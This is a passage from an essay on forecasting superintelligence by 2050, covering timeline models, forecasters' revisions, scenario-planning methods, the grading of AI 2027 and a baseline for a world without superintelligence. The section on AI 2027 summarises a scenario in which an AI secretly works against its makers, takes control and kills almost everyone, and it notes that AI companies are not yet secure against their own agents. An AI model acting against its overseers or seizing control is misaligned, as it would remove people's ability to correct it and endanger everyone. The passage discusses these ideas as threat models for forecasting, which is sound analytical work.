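Computing power, staff and data can't keep growing at recent rates forever. Kokotajlo and colleagues list chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible limits. When they rebuilt their model in 2025, slower growth in computing power and staff delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. Counting the computers needed to run experiments added another year. Such limits matter a great deal to a forecast for 2030 but much less to one for 2050, unless growth almost stops.

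An older model by the research group Epoch AI based its forecasts mainly on computing power. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a forum post on the model, reports that the model's default inputs give a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2036. Those inputs continued past trends, and Epoch's staff did not present the result as their overall view.

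Other forecasters start from the outside view. They ignore the details of AI and ask how often similar predictions come true or how often technology has changed the world so quickly. In 2021 Lifland thought there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He assumed then that people who work on AI, or on its safety, tend to expect it too soon. A straight line between his first two figures gives about 33% by 2050, not far below the panel's current 40%.

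An outside view is a sensible starting point, but it gives no rule for choosing which past cases count as similar. The record of exaggerated claims about new technologies suggests a lower probability than the record of AI exceeding forecasts since 2021.

### The best cases for early and late arrival

The best argument for superintelligence before 2050 is that twenty-four years is long enough for AI to pass most of the thresholds people have proposed, even if progress slows to a third of its current pace. Even Ege Erdil, Ord's example of a forecaster with long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord also cites Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines used to mean more than thirty years and now often mean ten or twenty.

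In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says critics have repeatedly named barriers that AI overcame within a couple of years. He thinks the most serious one left is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn a skill. But this may not prevent AI from automating AI research, because companies can generate huge amounts of data for that work, and the automated researchers could then work on the barrier. His median estimate for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. A delay might even make the final step quicker, because the world would have many more computers by the time someone found the missing idea.

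His history of broken barriers would be more convincing if someone had listed the barriers before knowing which would be broken. In December 2025 he said he was unsure how much progress AI had made towards learning continually from experience, as people do at work.

The case for late arrival starts with the gap between how well AI does on tests and how well it does real jobs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that Erdil's timelines are longer than Lifland's largely because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to real work. The two can therefore expect the same test scores and still have timelines that differ by decades. If Erdil is right, even a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend would be little help in predicting when AI could run a laboratory or a company.

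The recent speed of progress may also be temporary. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation for the faster trend since 2024 was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training budget. In December 2025 he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but by April 2026 coding progress had been faster than he expected.

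A shortage of chips or electricity might delay superintelligence by five years, and a false start in research might delay it by ten. Neither easily explains a delay of more than 24 years, which would require an obstacle that lasts for decades. One possibility is that today's methods lack something fundamental, as early attempts at powered flight lacked a light enough engine, and that nobody finds it before 2050.

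Governments might also prevent superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have proposed an agreement between the United States and China that would delay it until about 2040, or indefinitely if nobody learned how to make it safe. They give something like their plan a 5% to 20% chance. War could also cause a long delay. Ord notes that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, which would cut the West off from its largest source of chips. The forecasts that assume the fastest feasible progress leave out all of these possibilities.

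### How earlier predictions have fared

Several famous predictions of human-level AI used the computing power of the brain as a benchmark. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that it would come by 2029 and has kept to that date. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

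Kokotajlo and colleagues are generous in thinking that this approach has a surprisingly good record. Moravec's first date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's haven't arrived yet. Their predictions look good mainly because today's forecasters have moved towards them. Lists of past predictions are also less likely to include equally confident ones that now look foolish.

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050. Later versions of this method have tended to give earlier dates. Tom Davidson's model, which added the automation of AI research, first gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

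Survey forecasts have also moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' expected wait for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people fell by about 30%, according to Ord. The combined forecasts still had 80% intervals that stretched from years to centuries. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the exact numbers, because a researcher can excel at designing one kind of algorithm without being good at forecasting the whole field. Over about five years, Metaculus users' average expected wait for AGI fell even more, from around 50 years to around five.

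One person's forecasts over time are easier to interpret than a group's average, which can change just because different people take part. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their past median forecasts for AGI in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructions from the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the April 2026 figures come from the later update.

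| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they could make it now. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. He may have met a series of real surprises, including the mathematics scores that most forecasters underestimated, or he may have responded too slowly to each one. Since then, he and Kokotajlo have both moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) describes the same reversal. They and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved later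 during 2025, then Kokotajlo and Lifland moved earlier in 2026.

Some of the revisions came from correcting the model. In December 2025 the group pushed back its date for full automation of coding by three to five years, and improvements to the model contributed more to the change than new evidence about AI did. The old version had wrongly assumed that research doesn't become harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it had a bug. Correcting a model can therefore move a forecast substantially even when nothing in the world has changed.

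These recent changes have little effect on the probability of arrival by 2050. Someone whose median moves from 2028 to 2031 probably thought arrival by 2050 was very likely before the change and still does. But when Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2031, he went from thinking arrival by 2050 was unlikely to thinking it was probable.

### Does disagreement justify a broad distribution?

Ord argues that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates because well-informed people disagree and the evidence can't show which of them is right. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that other informed people are almost certainly wrong. He also points out that individual forecasters give wide ranges. Even Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, puts 24% of his probability after January 2037.

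The arithmetic supports him if the forecasters are equally credible, because someone who can't choose between two forecasts should average them. Kokotajlo gives a 76% chance of expert-level AI by January 2037, while the panel gives a less than 20% chance of AGI by then. The average is just under half, and the combined forecast leaves substantial chances for both the next few years and the second half of the century. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, which is another reason to widen a range.

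But counting opinions isn't always the right response to disagreement. Some of the spread comes from people using different thresholds, which isn't a reason to widen a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, gives a 50% chance by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, not superintelligence. Other disagreements, like the one between Erdil and Lifland about benchmarks, will become easier to judge as companies try to use AI for whole jobs. A person with good evidence on one of these disagreements shouldn't give both sides equal weight.

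Ord's argument is also more about how wide a distribution should be than where it should be centred. The panel and Kokotajlo both have broad distributions, but the panel gives about 40% by 2050 and Kokotajlo almost 90%. A broad distribution rules out near-certainty in either direction, but it isn't a reason to prefer one of those figures to the other.

Averaging three forecasts gives a rough probability of superintelligence before 2050. The panel's figure is about 31% if superintelligence follows AGI after five years. Ord's is about 66%, since AI that could take over the world is probably close to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's is at most about 90%. The simple average is 62%, and giving the panel half the weight lowers it to about 55%. Both averages are probably a little high, because Kokotajlo's figure is for a lower threshold and may not allow for governments slowing AI down. Roughly 50%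 is a reasonable starting point, though someone who trusts the panel most could defend 30%, and someone convinced by Kokotajlo's trends could defend 80%.

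## How are scenarios built, and do they improve judgement?

Scenarios try to describe what the world would be like if superintelligence arrives before 2050 and if it doesn't, which even a well-founded 50% chance of its arrival doesn't do. Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to work out how a nuclear war might start and what would follow, because there were no past nuclear wars to extrapolate from. *The Year 2000* later applied the method to society as a whole. Its list of innovations was a poor forecast, but the book also described a "surprise-free" future that continued existing trends, and several variations on it. Large companies took up this approach.

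The best known of these was the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario team, described the work in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). The team's first scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties about oil, which managers already knew about, so they did little to help with decisions. Wack's team then looked for developments that were bound to happen. Some of the main exporting countries were earning more from oil than they could spend, so they had little reason to keep raising production. The team concluded that a sharp price rise was coming. The price roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974.

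Shell's story did a lot to popularize scenarios, but it is a single case, told by the man who ran the team. Nobody knows what Shell would have decided without the scenarios, or how many other companies prepared for futures that never happened.

### Two drivers and four futures

The most common procedure today produces four scenarios from two uncertain drivers:

1. Choose a question and a date.
2. List the forces that could change the answer.
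3. Keep the two that are both very important and very uncertain.
4. Give each of the two drivers two possible outcomes, and combine them to get four futures.
5. Write a short history that leads to each future, and note what people would see early on if it were coming.

For US income per head in 2050, two natural drivers are the date when superintelligence arrives and how widely people use advanced AI.

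| | AI does most of the work in a few industries | AI does most of the work across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2040 | A few companies and armies have extraordinary machines, while hospitals, courts and building sites change slowly. | Machines do most intellectual work, and income could be several times the baseline. |
| No superintelligence by 2040 | Income is probably close to the $100,000 baseline. | Weaker AI spreads as electricity did, and income is moderately above the baseline. |

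The grid takes a few minutes to make and corrects the common mistake of assuming that early superintelligence must mean enormous incomes. But its bottom row covers both superintelligence in 2041 and no superintelligence at all, although the first would leave nine years for the economy to change. The top right cell could contain great prosperity or human extinction, because neither driver concerns whether people can control the machines.

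The drivers also affect each other. Early arrival leaves more time for AI to spread, and a superintelligent system could help people adopt it. Suppose there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2040 and a 50% chance of broad use by 2050. The table compares the probabilities of the four futures in two cases, one where the drivers are independent and one where early arrival raises the chance of broad use to 80%.

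| | Independent drivers | Early arrival makes broad use likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Early and broad | 20% | 32% |
| Early and narrow | 20% | 8% |
| Late or never, and broad | 30% | 18% |
| Late or never, and narrow | 30% | 42% |

In the second case, one future is more than five times as likely as another. A planner who sees four cells of the same size could easily spend a quarter of the available time on the future with an 8% chance.

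### More than two drivers

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted to avoid the limits of two axes when it built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then removed those that were mainly causes or consequences of other factors. For example, it removed a Chinese move against Taiwan as a cause and job losses as a consequence. The team turned each of the nine remaining factors into a yes-or-no question with a definition. One question is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.

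Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out a US-China arms race in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, because neither government would then see AI as urgent for national security. Taken literally, the four exclusions that the centre describes leave 210 combinations. The team cut these to about ten storylines mostly by using its own judgement.

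Such rules can exclude more than their makers intend. Another rule excludes worlds with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its rivals and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The last two conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese company with a year's lead would meet both. The rule therefore also excludes a future in which China is clearly ahead.

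In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff, with alternative endings. They wrote the storylines year by year and revised them after comments from 20 outside experts. In the early drafts, an arms race always led to open conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was also plausible, so the final set has both endings. They place the scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, though they admit that neither is precisely defined.

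Cross-impact analysis deals more directly with drivers that affect each other. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who ran the 1964 Delphi study, developed it later in the same decade. It has five steps:

1. List possible events and give each a probability of happening by the chosen date.
2. For every pair, state how much the first event would raise or lower the probability of the second.
3. Have a computer take the events in random order, decide by chance whether each one happens, and adjust the probabilities of the rest.
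4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each event, or combination of events, occurs.
5. Change one starting probability, for instance to represent a new law, and run everything again.

Writing the numbers down also exposes contradictions. In the example above, early superintelligence has a 40% chance, and broad use is 80% likely if it happens. The chance of both is 32%, so the overall chance of broad use must be at least that high. A forecaster who put it at 25% would have to change at least one answer.

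The main drawback is that the number of judgements grows quickly. Two events need two statements about influence, but nine need 72, and most would be guesses. The method also usually ignores effects that occur only when three events happen together. The Centre for Future Generations avoided some of this work by choosing factors as independent as possible, but the combinations it excluded show that they were still far from independent.

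### Working backwards

A planner can also work backwards from an end state, a method called backcasting. The planner describes the end state, lists what it requires, asks what must be in place shortly before that, and continues back to the present. Amory Lovins and others developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study how a country could reach a chosen energy supply.

Suppose a scenario ends with US income per head at $300,000 in 2050, and income grows by about 1.5% a year until AI changes the trend. If growth then jumps to 10%, the change has to come by about 2036. If it jumps to 30%, the change can come as late as about 2045. Anyone who predicts $300,000 should be able to say which of these paths is plausible and what would have to come first, such as enough power stations and robots to support growth of 10% a year.

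Most people use backcasting for futures they want. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also describes a future the group wants, though the group may or may not have worked backwards from it. It presents the group's plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Failing to find a path can also be informative. The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a disastrous ending and a hopeful one. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland says the team tried to write a hopeful ending that didn't depend on making AI safe within two or three months. They couldn't, because every version they tried needed the United States and China to behave in ways the team found unrealistic. This could mean that such a path is unlikely, or just that the writers hadn't thought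 of it yet. They later spent about a year on *AI 2040*, in which the two governments achieve a long delay.

### A dated narrative

*AI 2027* tells a single story with dates. In early 2027, an American company comes close to automating all its programming, and China steals the company's model. Over about a year, the AI then improves itself until it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A committee of company and government officials sees signs that the AI is working against its makers and has to decide whether to slow down. If the committee keeps racing, the AI gradually takes control and kills almost everyone in 2030.

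Lifland began a first draft of the AI 2027 scenario in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then later scrapped that draft and started again. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *The AI 2027 Report* (2025) lists the team's main inputs as extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes.

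In the war games, people played companies, governments and AI systems. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team has run more than 30 versions. Each starts in April 2027 of the story, the last point at which the team considers the story anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments would consider extreme moves, and the games diverged. Most ended with superintelligence, some included a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a few led to a world war.

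AI 2027 is set in 2027, although its authors expected AI to take longer by the time they published it. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began, but by publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland says that moving the whole story by a year would have been a lot of work, and the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years.

The most likely year can easily come before the median, because AI could be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster gives 18% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 13% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. Lifland and colleagues complain that four newspapers compared 2027, which was a most likely year, with the date the team's newer model gave for median inputs. By default those inputs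 were Lifland's, but the newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The team concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. With *2027* in the title, readers could easily take that year for the central forecast.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The story gives dates for its events, so people can check it. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the actual change in each measure with the change the story predicted. Overall, the pace of change was about 65% of what was predicted. The table shows some of the predictions.

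| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure is 65% if each category gets equal weight, but 75% if each of the 15 predictions does, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The grade for one measure also depends on what it is compared with. The length of software tasks that AI can complete was growing at 66% of the pace on a graph the team had published, but that graph contained an error. It was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model in which AI matched the story's dates.

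Lifland and colleagues graded the story again in August 2026 and put the pace of events at roughly 70% to 90% of what it predicted. Some of the rise may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which was far off. At 75% of the predicted pace, events take a third longer than the story says, which is just outside the 30% margin that Mullins allowed when grading older forecasts.

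Measuring the pace of progress also leaves out predicted events that didn't happen. The team found the story's early 2026 chapter, about the automation of programming, very accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter less so. In that chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The team saw no sign of this. The story also described the leading company as secure against criminal hackers and insiders, but the team judged that the real companies were not yet secure against their own AI agents. So the story has been more accurate about what AI can do than about how governments and companies respond, which is a serious weakness for any version that continues to 2050.

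Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), had a similar record. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten praises it highly but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he worked on the sequel, *AI 2027*.

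Dated stories still have the advantage that they can be graded against events. *The Plateau*, one of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, has AI progress levelling off by late 2026. If the *AI 2027* grading is even roughly right, that version of a slowdown is already wrong, though progress could still stall later. The grid of four futures for 2050 has no dates that could be proved wrong in this way, so nobody can learn much by comparing it with events.

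The Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, the Centre used figures on computing power from *AI 2027*, and one of its scenario writers, Daan Juijn, reviewed *AI 2027*. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent scenarios would be.

### Why detail is persuasive

Every detail a writer adds to a story makes the story less likely, since one more thing has to be true. But it often makes the story *seem* more likely, especially if the detail explains how one event leads to another. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

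Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982 and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most of the 115 participants were analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break has to happen in either case. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the break alone.

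The invasion gave people a reason for the break, while the first group had to think of one themselves. People make this kind of error less often when a question asks how many cases out of 100 would fit each description. This wording helps with questions about medical patients, but it is harder to imagine 100 versions of 1983, or of 2050.

A writer can limit the damage by estimating the probability of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The table gives these probabilities for a story about 2050.

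| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep adding computing power quickly until 2030 | 80% | 80% |
| AI automates most AI research by 2035 | 80% | 64% |
| Superintelligence follows by 2040 | 80% | 51% |
| Governments allow its wide use | 80% | 41% |
| US income grows by more than 10% a year before 2050 | 80% | 33% |

Each step looks likely, but the story as a whole will probably not happen. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the writer gave each step an 80% chance on its own, and the same things made all of them likely, the chance of the whole story could be as high as 80%.

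Critics sometimes misuse this arithmetic by treating the chance of the whole story as the chance of its ending. If the story has a 33% chance, its ending can be more likely than that, because other paths could lead to it. Income could grow by more than 10% a year even if AI automated research in 2037 instead of 2035. The *AI 2027* team reasons this way about its disastrous ending. Lifland says the team had to choose a specific goal for the AI and thought their choice had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. But they believe that a misaligned AI in charge of everything would end in disaster by one route or another. A critic of that conclusion has to dispute the other routes as well.

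Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a likely story either. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few of these surprises. Adding more would have made the story as a whole more realistic, but it would also have given critics individual events to call absurd.

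### What experiments have found

Scenario planners usually claim that their work makes people less sure of one future and more willing to prepare for others. Few studies have tested this with a control group, and their results conflict.

Imagining an event can change what people do. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, a researcher visited homes in Arizona when cable television was new there. Some residents heard about its benefits, and others also imagined themselves enjoying them. About 47% of the second group later subscribed, compared with 20% of the first. Imagining the benefits gave people hardly any new information, so the study is better evidence that scenarios persuade people than that they inform them.

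In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported a similar effect among experts. After thinking through detailed scenarios, for example about whether Quebec would leave Canada, they gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could see how almost any story might come true.

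Other experiments have been more favourable. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. This was probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. Meissner and Wulf (2013) asked management students to make a decision, describing it to some in terms of gains and to others in terms of losses. The wording had less influence on students who had first worked through a scenario exercise.

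The most realistic test is probably *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015). In three field experiments, transport professionals judged possible infrastructure investments before and after working with scenarios of the distant future. On average, they became neither more nor less confident. They approved of an investment more if it would be useful in the scenario they had studied, and less if it wouldn't. Those who used several scenarios came to prefer flexible options, such as buying land now and deciding later whether to build. These responses are sensible, but they mean whoever picks the scenarios can influence which projects are chosen.

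Scenarios can make short-term forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave people past sales figures for products and asked them to forecast demand and decide how much to produce. Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios harmed both the forecasts and the decisions.

None of these studies tracked decisions for decades to see whether they turned out well. Students in a laboratory also have less at stake than officials with a budget. The evidence supports using several scenarios to test a plan, but it gives little reason to think that reading them will improve anyone's probability estimates for 2050.

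The Threshold 2030 conference, held in Boston in October 2024, shows how much a scenario can differ from what the same people forecast. The research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting site Metaculus brought together 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters. The organisers described three levels of AI in 2030: somewhat better language models, systems that beat people at 95% of well-defined tasks, and systems that outperform humans at all intellectual work. Participants then wrote about how each would affect the economy. For the third level, they described unemployment as high as 40% and governments paying everyone a basic income.

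They also made forecasts for 2030 based on their own views of how AI would develop, and these predicted far smaller changes: 9% fewer programmers than in 2024, 6% more doctors, and little change in the share of income that goes to workers. The two sets of answers are consistent, because the forecasts average over all the levels of AI that participants thought possible, and most may have considered the third level very unlikely by 2030. Without a control group or forecasts from before the exercise, we can't tell whether the scenarios changed anyone's mind.

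The conference specified what AI could do at one date and asked economists for the consequences, while the Centre for Future Generations explored how AI, companies and governments would reach different situations and said less about particular industries. A study of 2050 needs both approaches, but neither set of scenarios helps much directly, because the conference's stop at 2030 and the Centre's end by 2032.

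### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Centre considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. Many planners in Shell's tradition agree. They fear that a manager will ignore a scenario marked "10%" and plan for the one marked "50%", a habit that scenarios are meant to break.

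Climate researchers have also argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future emissions without saying which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in the journal *Nature* that officials needed probabilities to judge how much danger they faced, and would otherwise make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so scientists can't estimate the probability of each emissions path as they would for a physical process. People may also change their choices in response to the scenarios.

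The reply is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the need for a judgement. A government that spends nothing on preparing for superintelligence before 2050 is acting as if its arrival by then were very unlikely or preparing would do very little good. The reaction to *AI 2027* also supports Schneider's fear. *AI 2027* stressed that its forecast was uncertain, but several newspapers reported it as a confident prediction of the year.

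Still, it would be a mistake to attach probabilities to the scenarios themselves. A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly, and a set of stories rarely covers everything that could happen. The Centre left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought them less relevant to policy, not because it thought them unlikely. Giving the five published scenarios probabilities that add up to 100% would wrongly imply that those worlds have no chance of happening.

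Probabilities belong on the two broad branches, with and without superintelligence by 2050, which together cover every possibility. A scenario can then illustrate one way a branch might turn out. Planners who don't trust even those probabilities can use robust decision making, a method for finding plans that work acceptably in many different futures.

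## What would 2050 look like without superintelligence?

Official projections describe much of what 2050 would look like without superintelligence, because they extend recent trends and don't account for machines that surpass people at nearly everything. The table gives a baseline for seven measures.

| | Today | 2050 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.2 billion | 9.6 billion | 9.0–10.1 billion |
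| People aged 65 or over | 0.85 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.5–1.9 billion |
| US income per head | $70,000 | $100,000 | $81,000–$133,000 |
| Fossil fuels without carbon capture, share of energy | 81% | No central figure | 35–70% |
| Low-carbon share of electricity | 41% | No central figure | 60–85% |
| Warming since the late 19th century | 1.3°C | 1.8–2.0°C | 1.8–2.5°C |
| Share of people living in cities | 45% | 48% | 46–53% |

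Some of these ranges are more trustworthy than others. The population range mostly reflects past UN projections, which rarely missed by more than 5%. In Müller and colleagues' model, US income has a two-in-three chance of falling within its range. The energy ranges are only the differences between one consultancy's scenarios, so they have no probabilities attached.

The 9.6 billion figure is a projection by UN DESA, the UN's department of economic and social affairs. Most of the growth will happen almost regardless of how many children people choose to have. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes 79% of the increase up to 2054 to the youth of today's population, since large generations have yet to reach childbearing age. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios news story, reports a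 lower estimate from researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, who think world fertility probably fell below the replacement level this year and expect a peak of around 9 billion in about 2056.

Population growth will be very uneven. According to *Населения Земли приблизится к 10 миллиардам*, a Kazakh report on the UN figures in Мой ГОРОД, Africa will grow from 1.55 billion people in 2025 to 2.47 billion in 2050, while Europe will shrink from 744 million to 703 million. The world will also be older. RZN.info reports that the US Census Bureau expects the number of people over 65 to rise from 852 million in 2025 to 2 billion in 2060. A straight line between those figures gives 1.7 billion in 2050, or about one person in six, compared with one in ten today. Allowing for an error of 12%, the size of past errors for the over-80s in Europe and North America, gives a range of about 1.5 to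 1.9 billion.

According to UN DESA, cities held 20% of the world's people in 1950 and 45% in 2025. Its report *Urbanization at a Turning Point* projects that cities will absorb two-thirds of population growth up to 2050, which would raise their share only to about 48%. The share would be 46% if they absorbed half the growth and 53% if they absorbed all of it. The definition of "urban" affects the figures more than how much of the growth cities absorb. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global urban population far higher than reported, UN data show* reports that 81% of people live in cities and towns by the UN's new uniform method, but only 58% by countries' own definitions.

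In *Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the share of energy from fossil fuels without carbon capture falls to 35% in the scenario with the strongest climate policy and to 70% in the one with the weakest. Warming is easier to bound, because the climate has recently been warming by roughly 0.2 to 0.3°C a decade. At that pace, total warming would reach 1.8 to 2.0°C by 2050. BCG's highest figure of 2.5°C would require nearly 0.5°C a decade, which looks unlikely.

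Christensen and colleagues' median estimate is that world income per head will grow by 2.1% a year, which would make it about 65% higher in 2050. Growth rates within one standard deviation of the median would make it between 27% and 113% higher.

### AI would still spread

Even if AI never became more capable than it is today, companies, schools and hospitals would have 24 years to work out what to do with it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known account of how that might go. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and separates three processes that people often treat as one. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products. These processes move at different speeds, and adoption is usually the slowest.

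An AI model may read scans very well in a test, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to show that it's safe, settle who is liable for mistakes, connect it to old record systems and change its staff's daily work. A better model doesn't shorten most of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in such high-stakes settings lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also consider exam and benchmark scores poor predictors of economic effects, because the scores measure progress in methods, not how useful products are. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

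Even if the effect of today's AI takes decades to arrive, a good part of it could show up in the 2050 figures. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity in US factories. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the productivity gains would come between about 2042 and 2062. At Acemoglu's estimate of 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year, AI would raise US income per head in 2050 from the baseline of $100,000 to about $103,000. At one percentage point a year, it would be closer to $125,000.

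The main reply is that a gradual start is weak evidence of what comes later. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* adds a reason to expect AI to differ from them. When engines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is hard to see where they would move if machines took over that work too.

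This reply is strongest if superintelligence exists. Without it, the best people still outperform machines at some important tasks, but the reply keeps some force because AI could take over much ordinary office work and still fall well short of the best scientists. The forum post also suggests that Narayanan may expect a gradual path to something very like AGI over the next few decades. If so, *AI as Normal Technology* is mainly a theory of how slowly society absorbs capable machines, and a person could accept it without expecting progress in AI to stop.

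### Why non-arrival is evidence

The baseline continues every recent trend except rapid progress in AI, which in many forecasts would lead to superintelligence well before 2050 if it continued. This exception needs an explanation, and whatever stopped AI progress would probably have affected other things as well.

Non-arrival would therefore be evidence about the rest of the world. Anyone who supposes that superintelligence hasn't arrived should raise the probability of everything that would have prevented it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a cause *C*, given no superintelligence (*N*), is:

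*P*(*C* | *N*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*N* | *C*) / *P*(*N*)

The table applies this to five possibilities. The numbers in the first two columns are invented, but they add up to 50%, the rough starting estimate reached earlier for the chance of no superintelligence by 2050.

| Main condition up to 2050 | Chance today | Chance of no superintelligence if so | Chance, given no superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
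| No lasting obstacle | 45% | 10% | 9% |
| A technical limit | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| Shortage of computing or power | 10% | 70% | 14% |
| A deliberate slowdown | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| War or another disaster | 10% | 80% | 16% |

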